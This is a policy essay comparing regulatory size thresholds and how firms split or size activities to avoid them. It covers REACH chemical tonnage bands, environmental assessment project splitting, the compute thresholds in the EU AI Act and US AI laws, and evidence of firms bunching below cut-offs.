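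The final law kept this idea for existing substances. Firms in the lowest band had to supply new toxicity data only if, for example, there were signs that the substance might cause cancer, or if it had hazardous properties and consumers used it widely. Otherwise they had to provide only its physical and chemical properties and any other information they already held. In practice, basic toxicity tests were therefore required from 10 tonnes for most existing substances, and from one tonne only for those that met such criteria.

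Under the rule, a warning sign raises *p*, so a smaller volume is enough to justify the test. Because fewer substances in this band would need the basic data set, the British draft also used part of the saving to add tests for acute toxicity, toxicity to algae and how readily the substance breaks down in the environment. This is the same choice as in the invented example, to run fewer tests that each find more.

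The draft treated persistence similarly. Firms that made or imported more than 100 tonnes of a substance that might persist and build up in living things would have to register it in the first phase, because a tonne of such a substance can do more damage than a tonne of something that soon breaks down. The lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order followed the same logic. No compute threshold now in force makes this kind of distinction.

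### The same project in different countries

Governments have set very different thresholds for the same kind of project under Annex II of the EU's environmental assessment directive. In early 2025, a developer who wanted to build eight large wind turbines in Ireland automatically needed a full assessment, because the Irish threshold was more than five turbines or more than 5 megawatts. In Germany, a full assessment normally became automatic only at 20 turbines, and officials would have decided individually whether a group of eight needed one. England, which kept the directive's system after Brexit, had no number of turbines that always required a full assessment, but officials had to consider whether one was needed for any group of more than two.

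At England's threshold of 2, officials start to consider whether a project needs an assessment, whereas at Ireland's 5 and Germany's 20 they must require one. The lower number therefore does not show that England was the strictest. Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025), which the Irish planning regulator commissioned, distinguishes *inclusionary* thresholds, at or above which a project always needs an assessment, from *exclusionary* thresholds, below which it needs neither an assessment nor an individual examination. A 2014 amendment to the directive expressly allows member states to use both.

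The seven systems that Fieldfisher Ireland compared combine them in different ways:

| Jurisdiction | Study automatic above a threshold | No examination below a threshold | Lower thresholds near sensitive sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Yes | No | No |
| England | No | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |
| Wallonia (Belgium) | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
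| Austria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Mostly individual examination | Mostly individual examination | No |

Housing shows the difference. Irish law requires an assessment for more than 500 homes, but planners must take at least a brief look at any smaller scheme of a listed type. In England, the threshold for individual examination is 150 homes, and smaller schemes are usually not examined unless they cover more than five hectares or lie in a sensitive area. Both countries would therefore examine a 300-home estate individually. Ireland would also examine a 100-home estate, despite its higher threshold, while England usually would not.

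Fieldfisher Ireland describes the trade-off in much the same terms as the invented example. If officials examine every project, they will examine many needlessly, but if a hard threshold excludes small projects, some will damage a protected site or species without anybody having considered it. The firm sees merit in what it calls a "traffic-light approach", which has an upper threshold, a lower one, and individual examination of projects between them, but it did not recommend any one system to the Irish government.

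Two thresholds fit the algebra better than one. An official's review adds little far above or below the point where a test becomes worthwhile, because the answer is already clear, but a brief review near that point can change the decision. The algebra also supports lower thresholds near sensitive sites, since the same building project threatens a larger loss beside a rare wetland than on an old car park.

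Researchers in Brazil studied how such differences affect a developer. They took four projects licensed in the state of Minas Gerais (a granite quarry, a petrol station, a sewage works and a hydroelectric plant), invented near-copies, and filled in licence applications for them in the three neighbouring states of the south-east. They then interviewed staff at the environmental agencies to find out what each state would probably decide.

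In Minas Gerais, the real quarry received its authorisation one day after applying, for a fee of less than $400, with no impact study or public hearing. In Rio de Janeiro, the same quarry would probably have needed a comprehensive study, at least one hearing and a fee of $28,841, and the process could have taken months or years. The petrol station also got its authorisation in a day in Minas Gerais, based on the owner's declaration that it met the rules, but São Paulo and Espírito Santo would probably have required environmental studies. Only the hydroelectric plant would have faced similar requirements in all four states, each of which would have required a comprehensive assessment.

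All four states relied mainly on fixed numerical criteria, so official discretion explains little of this. But they measured different things. For quarry size, Minas Gerais used cubic metres produced per year, Espírito Santo the area of the proven reserves, Rio de Janeiro monthly production capacity among other factors, and São Paulo both the area mined and the volume extracted. The researchers also suspected a political motive, since Minas Gerais has the country's largest mining reserves and may treat quarries lightly to keep the industry happy. They didn't examine whether any firm had moved to take advantage.

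AI law has avoided some of this confusion because all its thresholds count arithmetic operations, but the American states set theirs at ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore needs serious evaluations under EU law but is below California's threshold.

### How many AI models pass the thresholds

By the end of 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, four known models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, in March of that year. The EU's threshold was therefore just below the leading models, while the 10^26 in Biden's order was above all of them. This suggests that lawmakers decided which models they wanted to cover and then set the thresholds to match, which is a sensible way to start when nobody can estimate *p* or *L*. It also meant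 that the number of models covered would change quickly, because training runs were growing fast.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, had identified 33 models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Two of them were above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a more speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Another 22 models were probably below the EU's threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they had reached it.

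The count is uncertain because many developers don't publish their compute. Epoch AI rates its information as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models. For several others it estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. Its range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold. A literal reading of the developer's description puts Inflection-2.5, another model on the list, at 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch AI put it at 10^25 because it performed better than a predecessor trained at that scale.

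Kumar and Manning forecast how the totals will grow. They assume that the computing power available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, a compromise between estimates of 3.4 and 6.3. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Then they divide this training compute among models of different sizes as developers did between 2017 and 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically took about 90% of the total. They run this simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions to produce the forecast.

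| By the end of | Above 10^25, median (90% interval) | Above 10^26, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method, based on investment in the largest training runs, but its forecast for the higher threshold is similar. Its median is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24 at almost the same date. The forecast is about 10 if investment stalls and about 80 if it booms. By 2030, the range is 61 to 528. The agreement between the medians is weaker evidence than it seems, because both forecasts draw on the same database of notable models.

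Kumar and Manning also checked their simulation against the real counts from 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its 90% intervals. But they had fitted the simulation to data from 2017 to 2023, so a large miss would have been surprising.

At the lower threshold, the forecast has held up well so far. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, roughly two new models a month passed 10^25 in 2024. At that rate, the count would have risen from 33 in mid-2025 to 45 by the end of the year, exactly the median forecast, and would reach about 69 by the end of 2026, a little under the median but well inside the interval. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the EU's threshold in the following months, which would be a faster pace.

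Fewer models are publicly known to have reached 10^26 operations than were forecast. In a 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 and the two models on the mid-2025 list bring the publicly identified total to three, while the median forecast was seven by the end of 2025. At the usual growth rate of about fivefold a year, the largest known run should have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year after Grok 4.

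The count may be low partly because companies changed how they spend their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they put a lot of it into experiments to find more efficient training methods before committing to a huge run. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. The other likely reason is that a developer that crosses 10^26 and tells only the government doesn't appear in a public database. Three is therefore a minimum, and the true number could easily be within the forecast range.

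The number of models above 10^25 also differs from the number the AI Act covers. Some are available only in China, and a few generate video and may not count as general-purpose. Companies that substantially modify someone else's model could add to the number covered, but the forecasts leave them out. The database also has gaps further from the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations in 2025, but only 156 were notable enough to enter its forecast. As 10^25 falls further behind the largest models, forecasts for that threshold will probably become too low for the same reason.

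If the median forecasts are right, the EU's threshold would cover 53 more models than the American one by the end of 2026. With just one dangerous model among them and a test that detects 80% of dangers, the extra tests would pay for themselves if the harm avoided were more than about 66 times the cost of one test. The catastrophes these laws are meant to prevent would do far more harm than that, so the expense of testing is a weak argument for raising the EU's threshold. If none of the 53 is dangerous, the tests would provide only reassurance, and nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth.

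Staffing is a bigger problem. With 36 people, the Commission's evaluation unit would have about two models per person at the end of 2026 and more than four by the end of 2028, under the median forecast. Kumar and Manning say regulators could either build more capacity and impose lighter requirements on less risky models, or cover fewer models. Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that as of April it had not committed to doing so.

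Kumar and Manning also estimated how many models would be covered if the threshold moved with the frontier and included only new models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. The median is 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with no upward trend, which even a small unit could manage. But a model just above the threshold one year would fall below it the next, when somebody trained a larger one, even though it could still do as much harm as before.

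## What counts as one substance, one project or one model

A threshold of 100 tonnes or 10^25 operations needs an *aggregation rule*, a legal rule for which tonnes or operations to add together. Without one, a large activity can pass as several small ones that each stay below the threshold, and nobody studies their combined effect. Regulators call dividing an activity in this way *splitting*. Some people do it to avoid duties, but a railway company may build a line in sections because it can only pay for one at a time.

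### Tonnes per firm and per year

Article 12 of REACH sets a firm's data requirements by the quantity of a substance "per year per manufacturer or importer". The firm adds up everything it makes or imports of that substance in a calendar year, at all its sites. It leaves out what its competitors sell, and a subsidiary that is a separate legal entity does its own sum. The same total volume can therefore fall in different tonnage bands, depending on how many firms handle it. Suppose that 120 tonnes of a solvent enter the EU in one year:

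| How the solvent arrives | Tonnage band of each importer | Data each importer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| One importer, 120 tonnes | 100–1,000 | Annexes VII and VIII, plus testing proposals for Annex IX |
| Two importers, 60 tonnes each | 10–100 | Annexes VII and VIII |
| Twenty importers, 6 tonnes each | 1–10 | Annex VII, sometimes only in part |

Workers and rivers are exposed to the same 120 tonnes in every row. The EU-wide total would therefore be a better proxy for exposure than each firm's volume, and the agency has that total. ECHA (2012) decided to add up the volumes in firms' registrations and publish a total tonnage band for each substance. The law still bases each firm's duties on its own volume, probably because a firm knows its own figures but not its rivals'. If duties depended on the total, a firm could suddenly have to run expensive tests because another firm had started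 importing the same solvent.

Other parts of REACH reduce this problem. Firms that register the same substance must normally do so jointly and share their data, so the higher-band tests are required if any one of them is in the higher band. If a third firm imported 500 tonnes of the solvent, it would need the Annex IX data anyway, and the two smaller importers would only avoid paying a share of the cost. A manufacturer outside the EU can also appoint an "only representative", a single firm in the EU that registers for all the importers the manufacturer supplies. That firm registers the combined volume, so the purchases of two importers that each buy 60 tonnes from the manufacturer again count as 120 tonnes.

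Firms also need to know what counts as one substance, because few industrial chemicals are pure. Under ECHA's guidance, a material is normally a single substance if one constituent makes up at least 80% of it. A firm that sells an 85% grade and a 98% grade of the same chemical would therefore usually add their tonnages together.

The count starts again every January, so a firm can move between bands as its sales change. A firm that reaches a higher band must immediately tell ECHA what further data it needs. Cefic's *Brief Recommendations for Keeping REACH Dossiers Up to Date* (2025), a guide from the European chemical industry's association, advises firms to review their tonnage every year and update the dossier if they move up or down a band.

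### Who counts as the importer

Counting per importer only works if everyone agrees who the importer is. *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (Kokott, 2023) is about a court case in which this was disputed. In 2019 the Belgian company Triferto ordered a large quantity of urea from a firm in Singapore, for delivery to Ghent. The seller engaged a German company, Belor, to bring the urea into the EU and store it in a customs warehouse. Belor registered the urea with ECHA, but the Belgian authorities considered Triferto, as the buyer, to be the importer that should have registered.

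The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2024 that Belor could act as the importer. According to the summary in the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2024.6* (2024), the company that physically brings in a substance can count as the importer if it has its seat in the EU, has registered the substance, and is not helping anyone get around the law. The judges reasoned that registration exists to collect information about hazards, and that one registration per import is enough.

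The law firm Altius writes in *REACH obligation to register imported chemicals may be assumed by a person other than the buyer* that the ruling bars firms, for example, from shifting the importer's role between parties to split a quantity and stay below one tonne a year. The example concerns only the lowest threshold, but the same reasoning should apply at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

Two importers with 60 tonnes each may be rivals with their own customers, or they may each be bringing in part of a single buyer's order. The registrations would look the same, so an inspector would have to read the contracts to tell which.

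### Firms that lower their tonnage when ECHA asks for tests

A longer dispute concerned firms that moved to a lower band during a compliance check. In these checks, ECHA examines a firm's dossier and sends the firm a draft decision that lists the missing tests. The firm has 30 days to comment, the member states can propose changes, and ECHA then adopts the final decision. A firm that drops to a lower band before the final decision might owe far fewer tests.

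ECHA used to ignore such changes. *European Chemicals Agency to consider tonnage downgrades after the draft decision*, by the law firm Steptoe, quotes ECHA's 2019 statement that registrants could not downgrade their tonnage retrospectively once they had received the draft decision.

That June, ECHA sent draft decisions to BASF and its subsidiary BASF Colors & Effects about a zinc compound that only they had registered. Twelve days later, both companies moved from the 100–1,000 tonne band to the 10–100 tonne band. They said they had chosen the higher band because of an optimistic forecast, but production had stayed far below 1,000 tonnes and they planned to stop making the compound in 2020. This explanation did not establish whether production was below 100 tonnes. ECHA still demanded the Annex IX data, including a genetic toxicity test on rodents and a long-term study on fish. Two animal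 protection groups, including PETA's science consortium, supported the companies in the appeal.

ECHA argued that REACH lets it take account of a firm stopping production but not of a firm reducing it, and that any other rule would let firms escape their responsibilities. The *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2021) rejected the legal argument, because nothing in REACH rules out a downgrade to a lower tonnage band during a compliance check, and data requirements follow from the firm's current band. ECHA had also been accepting downgrades made after a check began but before it sent the draft decision, so the cut-off was its own choice. The Board made one exception, for a downgrade that amounts to an abuse of procedure because the draft decision was the main reason for it.

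ECHA changed its practice in July 2022 (*Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation*, 2022). It would now consider a firm's move to a lower tonnage band until it sent the final decision, if the firm could prove its volume for the previous calendar year. After that, the firm would have to supply everything the decision required, even if it stopped making the substance.

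The new practice also failed on appeal, in another BASF case. BASF had registered 1,6-dichlorohexane at 100–1,000 tonnes in 2013. It received a draft decision in January 2022 and moved down a band in May. It explained that a single customer had always bought more than 100 tonnes a year but had just announced it would need less. ECHA disregarded the downgrade because BASF's figures for 2021 still put it in the higher band.

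The *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2024) annulled ECHA's demand for Annex IX data from BASF. ECHA had looked at a single year, ignoring both BASF's production in 2022 and its explanation about the customer. The burden of proving an abuse was also on ECHA. ECHA had preferred a simple test based on volume because, it argued, firms can present almost any reason as a commercial one. But it used that test to determine whether there was an abuse, when the test was only a screen.

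Companies sometimes lose a customer or supplier at the wrong time. In another case, reproduced on lagen.nu, a registrant told ECHA that it had stopped production because a fire at a supplier's plant had cut off an ingredient that no other firm could match. A regulator can't tell an excuse from a real misfortune by the date.

In its advice to registrants, ECHA asks for volumes from the previous and current calendar years and says it weighs the available factors together. It also tells firms not to move to a lower tonnage band because of a temporary dip in volume. This approach is closer to what the Board wanted, though it takes more staff time than checking one number.

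The effect of a successful downgrade on safety depends on who else has registered the substance. Another firm still had to supply the Annex IX data for 1,6-dichlorohexane, but the zinc compound had no other registrant, so its tests could have been dropped entirely.

### When several building works are one project

The environmental assessment directive applies to "projects", and developers and officials have often disagreed about where one project ends and the next begins. *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic* (Pouikli and Tsakalogianni, 2022) describes splitting as dividing a larger project into smaller units before or during the assessment procedure. The Court of Justice has dealt with splitting in several judgments.

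In *Commission v Spain* (2004), Spain had not assessed a 13-kilometre section of railway. It argued that such short work on an existing route did not count as a long-distance railway, which always needs an assessment. The court looked at the whole line between Valencia and Tarragona, about 250 kilometres long. It reasoned that Spain's argument would let any government divide a long line into short sections and assess none of them.

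*Ecologistas en Acción* (2008) concerned Madrid's M-30 ring road, which the city was rebuilding through a series of separate works. A Spanish court asked whether the directive covered improvements to urban roads. The Court of Justice ruled that it could, and that authorities may not let works escape assessment by splitting them up when their combined effects are likely to be significant. In its 1999 judgment against Ireland, the Court had already criticised thresholds that ignored combined effects.

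*Regione Puglia* (2022) shows a limit to this principle. Italian law capped each offshore oil and gas exploration permit at 750 square kilometres. Global Petroleum, an Australian company, applied for permits for four adjacent areas, each slightly under the cap. The court accepted that one company could apply separately for several adjacent permits and hold them all, as long as the authorities assessed the cumulative effects of its projects.

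The English Court of Appeal made a similar distinction in *Larkfleet*, a case about a relief road near a planned housing development. According to Hawkins's *Case law when two developments constitute a single project*, the judges held that two sets of works do not become one project just because their effects add up, but each assessment must consider the cumulative effects. The road's assessment had considered its cumulative effects with the houses, so the challenge failed.

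Whether a project is part of something larger matters much more when the project is small enough to need no assessment by itself. In *Wingfield v Canterbury City Council* (2019), the English High Court gathered the relevant factors from earlier cases. Two developments are more likely to be one project if the same person owns or promotes both, if the authority decides on them at the same time, or if one could not function without the other. They are more likely to be separate if each is justified on its own merits and would go ahead without the other. None of these factors is decisive. A housing estate and its only access road would probably be one project even if different companies built them, while two estates by the same builder at opposite ends of a town would probably be two.

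A developer may also enlarge a project later. The English High Court ruled in *Baker* (2009) that authorities must then consider the whole development, including the change. The national rules had previously compared only the extension with the threshold, so a site could keep growing through additions too small to need examination.

Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, reviewed the literature, legislation, case law and practice, mainly in Spain. He found that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. He also criticised a narrow focus on developers who split a project to avoid an assessment, because projects are split in different ways and for different reasons. The three European cases differ in how the project was divided: by length of track, by construction contract and by permit area. He based his finding about how common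 splitting is on expert review, which is weaker evidence than a count.

Enríquez de Salamanca recommends, among other remedies, stronger *strategic environmental assessment*, in which authorities study a plan or programme before anyone proposes the individual projects. A transport ministry, for instance, would assess its plan for a whole railway before approving the sections. This helps even if nobody has a bad motive, because officials consider the combined effects before the plan is divided into projects. It does little for private projects that belong to no public plan.

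### Which operations count towards one model

The AI Act counts the *cumulative* compute behind a model. Under Recital 111, this includes *pre-training* (the long initial run that gives a model its general abilities), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The general rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

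| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model for distillation | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
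| Research that improves the model only through what staff learn from it | No |

Distillation means training a model, usually a small one, to imitate a more capable one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 operations, uses another 1 × 10^24 to generate private training material with it, and then trains a small model on this material with 2 × 10^24. The small model's total is 3 × 10^24, well below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from the large model. If the developer had instead merged the weights of two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each, the total would be at least 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold.

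One argument for leaving out the parent model's compute is that a large model may help to train dozens of small ones, and if each inherited the full 5 × 10^25 FLOP, even a weak model would count as a systemic risk. But leaving it out makes compute a worse proxy for capability in the small models that are strongest for their size. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a middle course by covering models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million.

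The Commission also accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a reported total of 1.05 × 10^25 may be anything from about 7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. That margin seems reasonable, since developers have to estimate the total before the pre-training run begins, but it can leave unclear whether a model near the threshold has crossed it.

### One provider, one model

Developers keep changing models after release, so the Commission also had to decide when a new version is a new model. Under its approach, a model's "lifecycle" begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same model. The compute used for fine-tuning in March and again in September is therefore added to a single total. Unlike tonnage under REACH, this total never restarts and cannot fall, so AI law has no counterpart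 to REACH's downgrade.

A provider can still argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the request. The Commission was stricter on this than the appeal board was with ECHA.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the broad definition, this deadline covers a model for its entire lifecycle, so an older model that its provider keeps improving appears to keep the later deadline, much as chemicals already on the market in 1981 kept their lighter treatment.

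It is also unclear whether a small model that a provider distils from its own large one counts as a separate model. The guidelines mention distillation as a reason for understanding "model" broadly, which suggests that the small model might be part of the large one's lifecycle. But their annex leaves the large model's compute out of the small one's count, which makes more sense if the two are separate.

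Many models involve more than one organisation. If a consortium has a model developed and puts it on the market, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the provider instead. As in the Triferto case, the role can move to another firm, but somebody must hold it.

### Changes by another firm

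Other companies often train a finished model further. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification takes more than a third as much compute as training the original did. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) emphasises that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

If an original model in the systemic-risk class was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for a company modifying it is a third of that, or 1 × 10^25. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 remains an ordinary user of somebody else's model, while one that adds 1.2 × 10^25 becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission presumes that the new model is also in the systemic-risk class, so the company must notify the Commission and carry out its own evaluations. For less powerful models, a new provider's duties cover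 only the modification, such as documenting the data that went into it.

If companies can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took, and the model is in the systemic-risk class, their threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company that added 5 × 10^24 would then be above the threshold, although it would be below a threshold based on the true figure. The original provider can therefore spare its customers a good deal of work by publishing how much compute it used.

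The Commission chose a relative threshold because larger models take more compute to modify. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on the same amount of new text takes roughly ten times as many operations, so a fixed threshold could cover a change to a large model but not a similar change to a small one.

The rule produces odd results just below 10^25. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^24 operations and somebody trains it further:

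| Who does the further training | Operations added | Combined total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original provider | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | The provider must notify the Commission |
| Another company | 2.5 × 10^24 (31%) | 1.05 × 10^25 | The company normally does not become a provider |
| Another company | 3 × 10^24 (38%) | 1.1 × 10^25 | The company becomes the provider of a model above the threshold |

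The first two models could be identical, just as 120 tonnes of a solvent are the same whether one firm imports them or two. The Commission can respond, since it can classify a model below the threshold by its own decision and the one-third figure is only indicative. But it would first have to learn that the model exists, and in the second case nobody has a clear duty to report it.

California's SB 53 has a simpler rule. It adds the compute for the original training run to the compute for any fine-tuning or other material modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. The wording isn't limited to the developer's own earlier models, so it seems to cover companies that build on someone else's model. Like *Baker*, the rule compares the whole, rather than just the addition, with the threshold. This could be harsh, because a company that added 1% to the compute of a model just under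 the threshold would cross it, even if the addition changed almost nothing.

One-third is a high threshold in practice because fine-tuning usually takes little compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes companies that become providers in this way as exceptional cases. The Commission expects the rule to matter more as companies use more compute for modifications. It has not changed the one-third criterion since publishing it in its guidelines in July 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 mostly concern other matters, such as deadlines for high-risk systems.

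### Measuring whether a model has changed

The size of a modification is also a proxy for how much the model has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe two approaches. A regulator can measure the change in behaviour directly, or infer it from how the model was modified, for example from the compute and data used in fine-tuning.

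For the direct approach, the regulator could compare the two models' scores across a range of abilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers can reveal changes that don't show up in the scores. If both models answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, their scores are equal, but each could be right on 30 questions that the other gets wrong, so they could differ on as many as 60.

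Direct measurement would help most with small modifications that have large effects. A little fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, which may matter more to a regulator than a much longer run that teaches it Portuguese, yet a compute threshold treats the longer run as the bigger change. But with direct measurement, somebody has to test the original and modified models before anyone knows which duties apply. The regulator must also decide how much change should trigger new safety tests, since different answers to harmless questions don't justify them.

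A regulator could combine the two approaches by keeping a compute threshold for large modifications and requiring a short check of whether smaller ones create new or greater dangers. Companies already know why they made a modification, so a few questions about its purpose might be enough to identify many of the important cases.

Even a perfect comparison of models would not detect a change in how people use them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that a system can move into a stricter class when someone takes a product designed for low-risk work and uses it in a high-risk area. The AI Act addresses this with separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that contain models.

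### Control, function and timing

Some of the factors from environmental law are easier to apply to AI than others. Common control is the easiest, and the Commission already relies on it by treating all of a provider's work on a model as one, including work by contractors. Its weakness is that companies in the same group may still be counted separately, as under REACH, where a parent company and its subsidiary each count their own tonnes. The phrase "on behalf of the provider" should cover a subsidiary that follows instructions, but it is less clear whether it covers two companies in the same group that each make their own decisions. California adds up revenue across a developer and its affiliates, and lawmakers could treat compute in the same way.

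A functional link is harder to use because it nearly always exists. A fine-tuned model could not work without the weights it came from, so a strict reading would count a popular open model and its thousands of adapted versions as one model. The dependence also runs only one way, whereas a housing estate and its access road need each other. It is fair to add the original's compute to the total for a model built from it, but not to make the original developer answer for every version that strangers produce.

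*Larkfleet* offers a better solution for those versions, which is to keep the models separate but require the assessment of one to consider the others. The Commission's reasoning already gives this some support. It justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risks. This implies that a provider in the systemic-risk class should consider smaller modifications when it assesses its own model, at least if it releases the weights for anyone to adapt.

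The functional test would be more useful for products that contain several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, ChatGPT passed each request to one of several models. The AI Act applies its threshold to each model separately. If a company offers a group of models only as a single product, and none of them would be much use without the rest, an environmental lawyer would probably call that one project. Adding up their training compute might still mislead, because two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each are not necessarily as capable as one trained with 1.2 × 10^25. Evaluating the product as a whole would avoid that problem.

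Timing is the least useful of the three for AI. Planners treat two applications that arrive together as a sign of a single project, but developers often build on models that are a year or more old, and a regulator can infer little about the risk from the gap. The developer's original intention is more informative. Under the guidelines, a provider must estimate the total compute it will use before pre-training begins, so the first estimate should include any fine-tuning it already plans. A planning authority could similarly ask whether a builder had already planned the second phase when it applied for the first.

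## How often firms size themselves to stay below a threshold

An aggregation rule stops a firm from avoiding a threshold by splitting one activity into several smaller ones, but the firm can still keep the whole activity just below the threshold, which is usually legal. Economists look for this by counting firms at each size. An unusually large number just below a threshold, called *bunching*, suggests that some firms chose their size to stay under it.

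The count needs something to compare it with, because small firms usually outnumber large ones anyway. Researchers sort firms into narrow size classes and fit a smooth curve to the classes that the threshold shouldn't affect. The curve then gives an estimate of how many firms would be near the threshold if it didn't exist. The surplus of real firms over the curve just below the threshold is the *excess mass*. In this invented example, factories need expensive tests once they make 100 tonnes a year:

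| Yearly output (tonnes) | Factories expected from the curve | Factories observed |
|---|---|---|
| 70–80 | 60 | 61 |
| 80–90 | 55 | 54 |
| 90–100 | 50 | 80 |
| 100–110 | 45 | 22 |
| 110–120 | 40 | 33 |
| 120–130 | 35 | 35 |

The excess mass is 30 factories, and 30 are missing from the two classes above the threshold, so the obvious explanation is that they moved down. The rate of avoidance means little unless one knows which firms are in the denominator. If the curve predicts 500 factories at or above 100 tonnes, 6% of them avoided the tests, but the rate is 35% among the 85 factories that the curve predicts between 100 and 120 tonnes.

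Firms also cluster at some sizes for reasons unrelated to the law, such as a preference for round numbers. The best studies therefore compare the same threshold before and after a change in the duties it triggers.

### Pig farms and rivers

In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its rules on manure from large livestock farms. The rules applied automatically to farms with 2,500 or more pigs weighing at least 55 pounds each. These farms had to apply for a permit and spread no more manure than their soil and crops could use, so some farmers would have to rent extra land or truck manure away.

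Sneeringer and Key (2012), in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff*, compared farms that fatten pigs for market in the US farm censuses of 2002 and 2007. The threshold was 2,500 pigs in both years. In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly across the threshold, but by 2007 it changed abruptly there. They estimate that about 8% of the potentially regulated farms near the threshold, and up to 23% in some states, had stayed just below it. Larger farms can raise each pig more cheaply, so these farmers gave up some savings to avoid the rules.

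Standard barn sizes made avoidance harder to estimate. A standard barn holds 1,200 pigs, so a farm with two can have 2,400, just below the threshold, without trying to avoid regulation. Sneeringer and Key's *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (2010), a preliminary version of the research, therefore compares the surplus of farms at 2,400 pigs with the surpluses at 1,200 and 3,600, where the threshold gave farmers no reason to stop. The share of farms at 2,400 rose after the new rules, unlike the shares at the other two sizes. The preliminary estimates of avoidance ranged from 4.6% to 7.6%. The lowest, equal to about 153 farms, accounted for standard barn sizes.

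These percentages don't show whether the rules made rivers cleaner. Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025), in *Size-based regulation and water quality*, tested this by linking Iowa's records of pig farms to pollution monitors downstream. Ammonia fell by 6–8 percentage points downstream of large farms, mostly in months of heavy rain, which is consistent with the farms spilling less manure and losing less of it from their fields. Phosphorus and dissolved oxygen improved little or not at all. Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt. The number of mid-sized farms had also grown relative to large ones, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the rules had little discernible effect on water quality overall.

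Avoidance may explain only part of the increase in the number of mid-sized farms. But a regulator who looked only at the large farms would have concluded that the policy had succeeded.

### Factories that agree to pollute less

The US Clean Air Act imposes stricter duties on a "major source" of pollution, which by default means a plant that could emit at least 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The threshold is lower in areas with dirty air, down to 10 tons for some pollutants around Los Angeles. The threshold applies to a plant's *potential to emit*, the most it could release given its design and the enforceable limits in its permit. An operator whose plant could emit 150 tons may agree to shorter hours or better filters that bring the figure down to 95 tons. The plant then becomes a *synthetic minor source* and avoids many of the stricter duties.

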